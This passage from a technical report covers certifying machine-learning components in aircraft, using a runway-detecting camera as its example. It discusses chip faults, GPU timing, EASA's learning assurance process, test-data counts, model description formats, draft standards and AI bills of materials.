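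These differences would usually move a runway corner by a tiny fraction of a pixel. They matter more where software uses a number to make a decision, for example by rejecting any runway that the network reports with less than 90% confidence. A detection close to that limit might be accepted in the laboratory but rejected in the aircraft. The manufacturer can largely control this by fixing the software versions, switching off kernel tuning and running the final tests on the processor that the aircraft will use. Without these steps, faulty chips are also harder to detect, because engineers often look for them by repeating a calculation and comparing the results.

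### Chips that miscalculate without an error signal

In silent data corruption, a processor returns a wrong result without signalling an error. The usual cause is a small manufacturing defect that affects only certain calculations, sometimes only at a particular temperature or voltage. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few such processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta had the same problem while training its Llama 3 language models, in a job that used about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *Silent data corruption*, an online summary of the subject, attributes six of the interruptions to silent data corruption.

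More recent figures from Google and Meta suggest that about one chip in a thousand silently corrupts data. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres have defects that the factory's tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 of these corrupt data silently. This rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer types were not clearly better. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit errors that used to worry engineers most.

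A defective chip does not fail just once. Google's known bad processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Multiplying this by the share of chips affected gives a rough average for all chips:

0.001 × 0.00082 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷ wrong outputs per hour

This rate is below aviation's limit for a major failure, but about eight times the limit for a hazardous failure and 800 times the limit for a catastrophic one. The comparison is rough because these were data-centre chips, avionics makers may select and test theirs more carefully, and many wrong outputs would do no harm. But the average can also hide large differences in risk between aircraft. In a fleet of a thousand aircraft with one such chip each, 999 might never have the problem, while the other would get a wrong output about every 1,200 flight hours.

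Longer acceptance testing would find some of the bad chips. On one of Google's machine types, a few days of tests before the machines went into use found only 12% of those that later proved defective. Chips can also go bad early in their service life. Of the chips that Google returned to their manufacturers for analysis, 29% failed tests that they had passed when new.

Software can easily catch a wrong result if it is infinite or not a number. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent circuit faults in a data-centre GPU and found that only 1.01% of the silent corruptions were of this kind. The rest looked like ordinary numbers. When bits flipped, usually more than one did, so engineers who test a safeguard by flipping single bits are testing it against the less common kind of error.

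A wrong number during training can affect every later step. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. Most of the errors were small, but some training runs ended with different weights or had sudden jumps in the loss. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, attributed 37 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs to numerical errors or silent corruption. They traced all 37 to seven host machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

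Automatic detectors still miss many faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% and 63% of the faults researchers introduced into two small language models, with one false alarm in 1,628 training steps. It caught 43% and 41% of the faults that changed only ten values. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that repeating the last training step after an alarm can limit the damage, based on tests with models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

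Salpekar and colleagues look for faulty machines by making training exactly repeatable. They give each machine the same data, force its libraries to use fixed methods and switch off automatic tuning, then compare the saved weights. Since rounding no longer varies, a machine whose weights differ from the others' probably has a hardware fault. The method cannot find a defect that the chosen data never triggers.

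For certification, a hardware fault during training matters less than one in flight. Training produces a frozen set of weights, which the manufacturer tests whether or not a faulty chip affected them, but the processor in the aircraft can develop a fault after testing. Running the same network on a second processor and comparing the outputs could reveal such a fault, provided that both processors round numbers the same way or the comparison allows for small differences.

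### Answers that arrive too late

An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so even an accurate runway position is out of date if it arrives late. Engineers therefore need an upper limit on the computer's response time, called the worst-case execution time. Measurements alone cannot establish this limit, because the slowest combination of events may not occur during the tests.

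Such a limit is hardest to establish when several cores share memory. Processors keep recently used data in caches, small stores that they can read much faster than main memory. If a program on another core fills a shared cache, it can push out data that the runway network is about to use. The network then has to wait for main memory, even though its code and input are unchanged.

EASA deals with this in AMC 20-193, its guidance on multicore processors. (An AMC, or "acceptable means of compliance", is a method EASA accepts for meeting a regulation.) The guidance assumes that each program is assigned to a core at start-up and stays there. The applicant has to document the settings that control how programs share the processor, identify how the programs could delay one another, and say whether the processor reliably keeps them apart. An applicant who wants to move programs between cores in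 flight has to show that strict limits make the result predictable.

GPUs fit this model badly. A GPU divides its work into many small pieces, and its hardware assigns each piece to one of thousands of units during operation. Manufacturers keep the details secret. Cima and colleagues give the example of AMD's Polaris 11 chips, which load about 650 kilobytes of microcode that nobody outside AMD can review. This microcode consists of low-level instructions that control scheduling and power, among other things.

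Physical conditions also affect timing. During Llama 3 training, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat changed how fast the GPUs ran. Two chips with the same product name can also differ, because makers often switch off faulty regions of a large chip rather than discard the whole chip, and data then has to take a different route around those regions.

Daedalean, which wrote the report's appendix on GPUs, did not consider the problem hopeless. A neural network runs the same few kernels on every image, and neighbouring units go through them almost in step, so engineers could time each kernel and build a good model of the whole. The company still called this hard, because the model would have to predict the behaviour of a scheduler that the engineers could not examine.

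### Bought-in chips and closed libraries

AMC 20-152A is the document through which EASA recognises the hardware standard DO-254, and it also covers complex chips that an avionics company buys ready-made. Daedalean compared its expectations with what GPU makers would provide:

| What AMC 20-152A expects | What Daedalean found |
|---|---|
| Access to manuals, known faults and later design changes | Makers treat much of this as secret and often correct faults in their drivers without announcing them |
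| At levels A and B, attention to how mature the chip is | Makers replace designs before they have had much time to mature |
| Evidence of reliability if the chip works outside its maker's limits | Makers may not have tested the chip at extreme temperatures |
| A way to approve any microcode that the maker has not qualified | The microcode is secret, and the customer cannot predict its effects |
| At levels A and B, evidence that unused functions cannot disturb the ones in use | Makers did not supply enough information, even after Daedalean had signed the required agreements |

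Daedalean wrote this account in 2021 to explain why it preferred another type of chip, and the account describes only one company's dealings with its suppliers. The economic argument is stronger. Aviation buys far fewer GPUs than other industries, so the makers have little reason to disclose their designs or to support a chip for the lifetime of an aircraft. Since two of the expectations apply only at levels A and B, a GPU would be easier to justify for a display that the pilot checks than for a camera that feeds the autopilot.

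The software that runs on these chips is often closed as well. NVIDIA's cuDNN and cuBLAS, two widely used libraries for neural-network arithmetic, come as compiled files without source code. Tabani, Kosmidis and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem when they compared Baidu's driving software Apollo with the car industry's standard in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262 Software Guidelines*. Apollo's own code is open, so an assessor can check it against coding rules and measure how much of it the tests exercise, but can do neither for the closed libraries that Apollo's networks call.

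Structural coverage is of little use for assessing a trained network, but it is still useful for a library like this. The library may multiply small matrices by one method and large ones by another, and a branch that no test has reached could contain an ordinary programming mistake. Assessors could look for such mistakes in an open-source library, but they could not always do so by reading the code. Some frameworks generate their kernels automatically from templates, and Daedalean doubted that a person could review the resulting code.

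### From the chip designer to the aircraft

Several companies contribute to a chip before the avionics manufacturer receives it:

| Company | What it contributes | What the manufacturer can rarely check |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Overall design, microcode and drivers | The internal design and the full list of known faults |
| Suppliers of licensed circuit blocks | Ready-made sections, such as processor cores and memory controllers | How each block works and whether the designer altered it |
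| Foundry | The silicon itself | Which defects its tests missed |
| Packaging company | Connections, casing and sometimes memory | Whether assembly damaged the chip |
| Distributor | Storage and delivery | Whether the parts are new and genuine |

A hardware bill of materials lists the physical parts of a product, much as an AI bill of materials lists models and datasets. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a framework for such lists in 2023. A list can give each part's name, maker, part number and place of manufacture, and show which parts contain others. If a memory maker announces a fault, the manufacturer of the runway computers can find which of them contain that memory.

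For most chips, the component list identifies only the packaged part. It seldom names the licensed circuit blocks inside, and it does not describe what the microcode does or which regions the manufacturer has disabled. Each entry also normally describes a type of part, but silent corruption comes from defects in individual chips, so a chip that miscalculates can have the same entry as one that works correctly.

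Serial and batch numbers would help engineers check whether a defect had affected other chips made at the same time. Engineers can use these numbers well only if someone finds out what went wrong in the first chip, and often no one does. Google sends less than 10% of its defective chips back for detailed analysis, according to Mitra and colleagues, and the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those they analysed.

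### What more predictable equipment costs

Daedalean chose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures. Its engineers can lay out a circuit for the network's arithmetic, set the order of every addition and calculate how long each step takes. They can also trace the circuit to its requirements under DO-254. Fixed-function accelerators, which do little except neural-network arithmetic, can offer similar predictability because they leave fewer decisions for run time.

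Such chips are less flexible, however, and FPGAs are usually slower than high-end GPUs on large networks. Daedalean's products needed 2 to 5 trillion simple operations per second for each camera, and the company expected that figure to rise. Like any other chip, an FPGA comes from a foundry and a distributor, and a manufacturing defect can make it miscalculate.

Developers who keep the GPU can use deterministic kernels, which always add numbers in the same order. In the Thinking Machines tests, a smaller language model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one, which is about 60% longer than with ordinary kernels. The company had not tried hard to make the deterministic kernels fast, so the slowdown could shrink. A runway network that slowed in the same proportion, from 40 to 65 milliseconds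 per image, could still process ten images a second. The kernels would make its answers repeatable, but would not guarantee a maximum delay or detect a faulty chip.

Open interfaces reduce the amount of secret software between the network and the chip. In 2022 the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, released Vulkan SC, a reduced version of its public GPU programming interface for safety-critical systems. Developers compile the GPU's programs before installation and reserve memory in advance, so less can change during operation, but they give up any speed they might gain by tuning those programs on the aircraft's own chip. Because the specification is public, several suppliers can write drivers for it and produce the evidence that an assessor needs. The chip's scheduler and microcode can still be secret.

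## Tracing through the data and the training process instead of the code

Engineers can link a requirement to the images they collected, the training run and the tests of the trained network, even though they cannot link it to the network's weights. Aviation's main proposal for replacing code-level traces, learning assurance, relies on these links. Learning assurance is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. EASA's definition, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, closely follows the one for conventional development assurance but substitutes "learning process" for requirements, design and implementation.

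EASA developed the idea in a joint study with Daedalean, covered in Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021) quotes the agency's reasoning from a later paper. EASA thought it was hardest to guarantee that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on unseen data, so it wanted assurance to focus on the learning process and on whether the data are correct and representative.

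### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of each level. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the model, and calls the result W-shaped. The diagram in EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a research project on approving machine learning, puts the system above a dashed line and the AI work below it. The committee writing the industry standard also uses a W, but its first V covers the model and its second covers building the model into ordinary software and hardware.

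Suppose the runway camera only draws an outline of the runway on the pilot's display, and the hazard assessment puts its failures at level C. The system must place the runway to within 10 metres sideways at distances of up to 3,000 metres. The camera spreads a 60-degree view across 4,000 pixels, so at 3,000 metres one pixel covers about 0.8 metres, and 10 metres is about 12 pixels. The engineers allow 4 pixels for errors in the lens and mounting. That leaves 8 for the machine-learning constituent, the unit made up of one or more models and their input and output processing.

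| Step | New trace link | Evidence the manufacturer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | From the hazard to the 10-metre limit, and from there to 8 pixels | Hazard assessment, assurance level, division of the error |
| Operational design domain | From the requirement to each limit on weather, distance and surroundings | The reason for each limit, and the matching limits in the pilot's manual |
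| Data requirements | From each part of the domain to a number and quality of pictures | The calculation behind each number |
| Datasets | From each data requirement to named pictures | Flight, camera, runway, labeller and checks for each picture; a hash of the whole set |
| Training | From the datasets to one set of weights | Code version, settings, random starting point, log, hash of the weights |
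| Checks on the trained model | From each requirement to test results | Results for every part of the domain, including the failures |
| Conversion | From the trained model to the inference model | Model description, list of changes, comparison of outputs |
| Checks on the target device | From the inference model back up to the system requirement | Accuracy and timing on the aircraft's processor, with its library versions |

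An assessor can follow this chain from the hazard to one identified set of weights and back. If the outline is wrong over snow, the engineers can find which data requirement covered snow, which pictures met it and which training run used them, but they cannot find which weights in the set caused the error.

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02, attaches numbered objectives to these steps. One of its worked examples is a visual landing system from the project with Daedalean. In the summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, DM-07 and DM-08 require the applicant to define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data would be, then check the datasets against that definition. For the model, LM-02 and LM-05 require suitable measures of performance and results on independent data. LM-04 requires a numerical bound on errors with new inputs, which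 is difficult for large networks because the formulas for such bounds give figures too high to be useful. MLEAP looked for practical ways to meet this objective.

LM-03 requires the applicant to identify the machines and libraries used for training, and to qualify them if the safety argument relies on them to produce a sound model. Few applicants will want to qualify a general-purpose training framework, and EASA prefers that they rely on it as little as possible and examine the frozen inference model instead. This makes the hash of the finished weights more important than the ability to repeat the training run, since the same run may produce slightly different weights on different chips. LM-06 requires the applicant to document every change made to the model between training and deployment on the aircraft, and to show that it has not made the model worse.

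The same approach helps with the hosted model that drafted the runway labels. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, proposed that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people check every drafted label against the picture, the assessor can examine their checks instead of the hosted model. Checking only one label in fifty would not be full verification, because the manufacturer would still be relying on the model for the other 49.

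### Deriving a data requirement and counting the pictures

Engineers can turn "the data shall be representative", which no one can check, into a checkable requirement by dividing the operational design domain into cells and working out how many pictures each cell needs.

For the runway camera, they might choose three bands of visibility, four bands of distance and five kinds of background, which makes 60 cells. Suppose the model may misplace the runway by more than 8 pixels in at most 1% of pictures in any cell, and the manufacturer wants to show this with 95% confidence. By the 3/p rule, that takes about 300 test pictures per cell with no errors over 8 pixels, or 18,000 in total.

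Frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so the engineers should collect the 300 pictures for each cell by taking only one picture per distance band from each approach to a runway. Each approach then adds one picture to each of four cells, so the engineers need 300 approaches for each of the 15 combinations of visibility and background, or 4,500 in all.

Now suppose the manufacturer sets aside 6,000 recorded approaches for the final test:

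| Visibility | Grass | Forest | Town | Water | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 km | 1,450 | 820 | 1,100 | 410 | 95 |
| 5 to 10 km | 610 | 350 | 480 | 190 | 40 |
| 3 to 5 km | 170 | 90 | 140 | 50 | 5 |

The total is well above 4,500, but 8 of the 15 combinations fall short. Only five approaches combine snow with poor visibility. Even if the model gets all five right, the manufacturer can only rule out an error rate above 45%, since a model that failed 45% of the time would still pass five in a row about one time in 20. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this, because those five approaches are less than a thousandth of the test.

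The engineers can fly more approaches in bad weather, generate artificial pictures and argue that they are realistic enough, or shrink the domain. If the manual forbids using the display over snow or when visibility is below 5 kilometres, eight combinations remain, and only water at 5 to 10 kilometres is short, by 110 approaches. Traceability is useful here because it lets the engineers turn a gap in the data into a limit that the pilot can read.

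Aravantinos and Diehl complained that links from requirements to training pictures are too coarse to justify including any particular picture. Cells partly solve this problem because they provide a reason to include a picture of a forest in haze, and they let an assessor see that the 1,450th clear approach over grass adds very little.

Three hundred pictures per cell is a bare minimum, and a rather impractical one. A model that misses only one picture in a thousand, ten times better than the requirement, would have a 74% chance of getting through 300 pictures in one cell without a miss, but less than a one in ten million chance of doing so in all 60 cells. A sensible plan has to tolerate a few misses, which requires more data. If it allows five misses per cell, each cell needs about 1,050 pictures. The same model would then pass in all 60 cells about 95% of the time (assuming that its misses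 are independent), and the manufacturer would need nearly 16,000 approaches.

Adding conditions multiplies the number of combinations. With three times of day, four sun directions, three runway surfaces, and rain or no rain, the 15 combinations become 1,080, and the minimum number of approaches rises to 324,000. Engineers can cover only every pair of conditions instead, but they may miss an error that occurs only when three or more combine, such as low sun on wet concrete by the sea.

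Carmakers have the same difficulty. According to a presentation by the safety consultancy exida (2025), the car industry's document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, requires developers to identify gaps in their data, write dataset requirements, and analyse and verify the datasets, but it can be unclear how to meet these requirements. The consultancy suggests finding the factors that most affect the model, checking that the training and test sets cover the full range of each, and using the model only within those ranges. This is good advice as long as somebody knows the factors. If nobody thought of dirty lenses, all 60 cells could be full even though every picture came from a camera with a clean lens.

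An error rate of 1% per picture is also far above the level C ceiling of about one failure in 100,000 hours, and the designers will have to achieve most of the reduction outside the network.

### Describing the model so that someone else can build it

Training usually happens in one program and inference in another, often written by a different team for a different chip. That team needs a complete and unambiguous description of the model. A list of the weights is not enough, as a small example shows.

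Take a row of four pixels with values 1, 2, 3 and 4. A layer adds up three neighbouring pixels, moves along by two, and adds them up again. The second group runs off the end of the row, so the program has to add a zero somewhere:

| Where the program adds the zero | Row it works on | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 6 and 7 |
| At the start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 and 9 |

Either the start or the end is a reasonable place for the zero. But if the training program puts it at the end and the program in the aircraft puts it at the start, every such layer shifts the picture slightly, even though the weights are identical, and the runway's corners may move with it.

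ONNX, an open file format that Microsoft and Facebook introduced in 2017, records a network as a graph of standard operations, along with the weights and settings of each. One of those settings specifies which side gets the extra zero. The format was designed to let models move easily between programs, but two programs can read the same ONNX file and still differ in details that the specification leaves open, such as the order in which to add up a long sum. An ONNX working group has been preparing a safety-related profile, known as SONNX, to remove that freedom. The group aims to define a restricted set of operations precisely enough for an engineer to write the code from the definition and for an assessor to check it. Gauffriau, de Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal Description of ML Models for Unambiguous Implementation*, took a similar approach with another format, NNEF.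 They extended it so that a description could also record how engineers split the network's work between processing units, and then implemented such a description on an NVIDIA board.

With an exact description, getting from the trained model to the aircraft becomes ordinary engineering again. The description serves as a detailed set of requirements, and each operation in it traces to code that a person can read and test under DO-178C. If the code follows the description in every detail, including the order of the additions, the inference model reproduces the described model exactly, and test results for one hold for the other. This is perhaps the most solid link in the process, but it does not show whether the described model is good at finding runways.

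Quantisation weakens that claim. To save memory and time, engineers often round each weight to one of 255 evenly spaced eight-bit values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, these values are 1/127 (about 0.0079) apart, and a weight of 0.4237 becomes 54/127, or about 0.4252. Rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.0039, but a neuron may add up a thousand weighted inputs. If the inputs are all 1 and every rounding error has the same sign, the total is off by up to 3.9. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.07. The guaranteed limit is more than 50 times the likely error, so engineers seldom get a useful guarantee this way and have to measure the effect instead.

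The manufacturer could keep the original model as the reference and show that the quantised one stays close to it. If, for example, half a pixel of the 8-pixel allowance is set aside for conversion, the original has to pass its tests with a limit of 7.5. The manufacturer then runs both models on the same pictures and records the largest difference, which covers only those pictures. Alternatively, it could quantise first, write the exact description of the quantised model, and run all the final tests on that. The claim of exact reproduction then applies again, and is even easier to meet than before, because whole numbers, unlike rounded fractions, give the same total when added in any order, as long as the total fits in the space provided. The manufacturer has to repeat any tests or proofs it completed on the original, but quantising first still looks like the better choice for an eight-bit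 model.

Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can verify the fidelity of the implemented model only in the integrated system, not by examining software and hardware items separately. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, the earlier certification does not automatically carry over, and the manufacturer has to work out which objectives to meet again.

### Explanations for developers and explanations for pilots

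EASA divides explainability by audience. Engineers and auditors need enough technical insight to debug a model and justify its behaviour, both during development and after an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use while they work. EASA also wants systems to record data in service, so that manufacturers can monitor performance and investigators can examine the records.

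A heatmap of the runway picture might help a developer work out why the outline jumps near hangars. A pilot 20 seconds from touchdown cannot use the heatmap and needs to know whether to trust the current outline. A display can meet that need by removing the outline when the picture is outside the model's tested conditions, without explaining the network.

EASA particularly emphasizes the explanation for users when a person keeps control of the system. The developer's explanation is harder to supply honestly. Bezzecchi and colleagues list heatmaps and rule extraction among the acceptable techniques, but several popular heatmap methods produced much the same picture after researchers scrambled the network. EASA partly allows for this by expecting additional safety measures where nobody can get full insight into a model's logic.

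### Tracing one answer back to the training examples

The lineage in the table shows that a picture was in the training set, but not whether it contributed to a particular mistake. Researchers in training-data attribution try to establish this. The obvious method is to remove the picture, retrain the model and see what changes, but testing each of a million pictures this way would take a million training runs.

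Influence functions, which statisticians had used for decades before Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer without retraining. The estimated effect on the loss for a test example, when training gives slightly more weight to a training example z, is

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are the directions in which each example would push the weights, and H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights.

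A model with one weight, which it returns as its answer every time, shows how the estimate works and where it is inaccurate. Suppose training sets that weight to the average of five labels: 10, 11, 9, 10 and 20. The average is 12. Without the 20, which looks like a labelling error, it would be 10, so that label raises the answer by 2. The influence calculation gives an effect of (20 − 12)/5 = 1.6, because it uses the slope at the current weight and treats the slope as constant while the label is removed. With thousands of examples, the difference would be negligible.

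A deep network has many different sets of weights that fit its data about equally well, and retraining without one picture may lead to a quite different set. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence function estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that their accuracy varied a good deal between test examples. Bae, Ng and colleagues partly defended the method in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They argued that influence functions are poor at predicting the result of retraining but good at approximating a related quantity, roughly how the existing network would change if it were trained to forget the example while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They considered that enough for finding mislabelled examples.

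When a model misplaces a runway, an engineer can use a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced the result to look for labelling errors. If three of the top ten have their corners labelled in the wrong order, the engineer can confirm this by looking at them, so it does not matter much if the ranking is rough. An assessor who wanted proof that no bad picture had affected the result would need a far more reliable method.

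OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2025), takes a more literal approach for language models. It searches a model's complete training text, which runs to trillions of words and word fragments, for word-for-word matches with the model's answer and returns them within seconds. A match proves that the passage is in the training text but not that it caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users against reading it that way. The search also needs the complete training text, which most commercial developers do not publish. The method has no direct equivalent for the runway camera, because two photographs of the same runway never match pixel for pixel.

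### Where the standard and the European rules stand

DO-178C works on both sides of the Atlantic because an international committee wrote it and both authorities accept it. The intended equivalent for machine learning has two numbers, ED-324 from the European standards body EUROCAE and ARP6983 from its American partner SAE International. As of October 2026, it is still unpublished. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) collected further comments. EUROCAE's annual report of June 2026 still listed the standard as in development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples to follow in June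 2027.

EASA had worried that the standard would come too late for its own rulemaking, and it was too late for the first round. On 10 November 2025, the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA says the specifications are meant to cover the aviation fields the Act names and to be extendable to others.

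| Document | Status in October 2026 | Kinds of AI | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning, frozen before use | Assurance level C and below |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024; not binding | Machine learning, mainly supervised | Assistance to people; people and AI working together |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; consultation over | Supervised and unsupervised learning | The same |
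| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and hand-written symbolic AI | Adds advanced automation, with people remote or absent |

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period on the first had closed in March, that the industry was waiting for EASA's responses, and that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular fields. EASA (2026) calls Proposed Issue 03 the last concept paper under its current plan.

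The committee left out information security and human factors, which it is covering in separate reports, and has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. EASA has said it too will at first accept only machine-learning constituents with no level A or B items. The standard would therefore cover the runway display in the example but not the version that steers the autopilot close to the ground.

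### The American objection

A simple case supports the FAA's objection that the draft focuses on the development process and neglects the delivered model. Suppose the manufacturer trains its runway network twice, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. The two development records will differ in only one line, so an assessor who checked only the records would have to accept both networks or neither. But the networks will have different weights and will probably make different rare mistakes. Similarly, the highway networks that Cheng and colleagues trained on the same faultless data suggested different sideways speeds.

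The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | For the runway display |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the right answers in the development data | A typical corner error of 2 pixels on those pictures |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its operational design domain | Where it draws the runway in clear air, and in fog |
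| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model predicts | The share of new pictures with a corner more than 8 pixels out |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The 95% attached to that share |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | How far a corner moves when the picture gets slightly darker |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover all valid inputs | The counts in each cell |

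Five of these concern the model, but data completeness does not, and an assessor can establish it only from the sort of records that EASA wants. Assessors also need those records to judge expected error. Test results indicate how the network will perform on new runways only if the test runways were not in the training data, and nobody can tell that from the finished network.

The committee's slides went to an FAA meeting but do not mention the objection, although part of them reads like an answer to it. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with requirements set at system level and safety in machine learning defined as performance against agreed thresholds. Developers have to verify the trained model and document how they made it. To limit the harm from anything they miss, the draft excludes models that keep learning and any use above level C. EASA's 2026 paper for the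 Asian and Pacific authorities argues for process more directly, saying that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

This answers the charge that the draft ignores the product, but it does not settle how much weight the process should carry when the measurements are good and the records are poor. The supplier who fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Base might have a network that does well on all six characteristics, with fresh pictures in every cell, while nobody can say where the base model's training photographs came from. An authority that puts the product first has some room to accept such a network for a modest use, but one that wants each version traced back to its raw data has much less. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, warn that if the authorities do not agree, applicants may have to do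 the work twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

### AMLAS

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) in 2021. AMLAS covers much of the same ground in the form of a safety case. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for an argument and a list of things to produce. A developer who has counted the pictures in 60 cells must also argue that these are the right cells and that the counts are sufficient, and a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails. The W-shaped process mostly leaves that reasoning to the assessor. AMLAS is not specific to aviation and has no assurance levels, so it gives less guidance on how much evidence is enough. The committee behind ED-324 drew on it,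 but a manufacturer that followed AMLAS alone would still have to persuade the authority that its argument was strong enough.

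## Parts lists and signed records for AI components

A manufacturer that follows the W-shaped process will have good records of its own data and training, but it depends on other companies for records of the base model, the libraries and the chips. Software companies use parts lists to pass this kind of information to one another in a form that computers can search, and digital signatures to show whether anyone has altered it on the way. Developers are now adapting both for machine learning.

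### How a software bill of materials works

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a program. The runway display might use a library for decoding images, which uses another library for decompressing data, and the SBOM lists both. When someone finds a fault in the decompression library, a manufacturer with good SBOMs can search them for the library's name and version. Without SBOMs, engineers have to take each product apart to see what is in it.

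In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the minimum contents of a software parts list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm, and the other components it depends on. The remaining nine describe the list itself, including who compiled it, when, and with what tool.

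The 2021 version covered only top-level components, but the new one covers all components, however deeply nested. This is because CISA also wants buyers to be able to conclude that a new fault does not affect a product if the faulty component is not on the product's list, and one missing entry can make that conclusion wrong. For the same reason, anyone who leaves a field empty when writing the list has to state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

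A producer can later issue a security advisory saying that a reported fault does no harm in its product, for instance because the program never calls the faulty function. It is hard to see how a producer could say the same of a bad batch of training pictures, since every picture can affect all the weights.

### What an AI bill of materials adds

An ordinary SBOM covers the libraries around a neural network but may not cover the network's origins. CISA's rules allow authors to leave out files that are not code, which arguably describes both a file of weights and a folder of pictures. The agency accepts that AI systems may need extra entries but does not define any. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, and the links between them. Here is a shortened record for an imaginary version of the runway network:

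| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Runway outline 2.3 |
| Supplier | Supplier A |
| File hash | 7c1e…40b9 |
| Parent model | ConvNeXt-Base, from Meta; hash 52da…9e03 |
| Parent's training data | ImageNet-1K; conditions in which people took the photographs unknown |
| Fine-tuning data | Approaches 5, recorded by Supplier A; Winter 3, bought from a data company; a hash for each |
| Test data | Approaches 6; hash |
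| Source of draft labels | Hosted model; exact version withheld by its provider |
| Training run | Run 118, 14 March 2026; code version, settings, random starting point |
| Libraries | Training framework and arithmetic libraries, with exact versions |
| Hardware | Eight data-centre GPUs for training; flight processor for inference, with a link to its hardware parts list |

### Working a recall

Suppose the data company announces that 300 pictures in Winter 3 have wrong labels because its staff marked the edge of the ploughed strip instead of the edge of the runway. The aircraft manufacturer searches the records of its five networks in service.

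The search starts with one suspect item, Winter 3. It looks for every record that lists a suspect item as an input, adds the networks those records describe to the list of suspect items, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The first pass finds Runway outline 2.3. The second finds two more networks that depend on Runway outline 2.3, although neither used Winter 3 directly, and the third finds none.

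| Network | Relevant entry in its record | Result | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway outline 2.3 | Fine-tuned on Winter 3 | Affected | 120 |
| Taxiway outline 1.0 | Parent model: Runway outline 2.3 | Affected | 35 |
| Small runway outline 1.1 | Runway outline 2.3 drafted its labels | Affected | 20 |
| Runway outline 2.2 | Every dataset declared back to the base model; Winter 3 not among them | Cleared | 90 |
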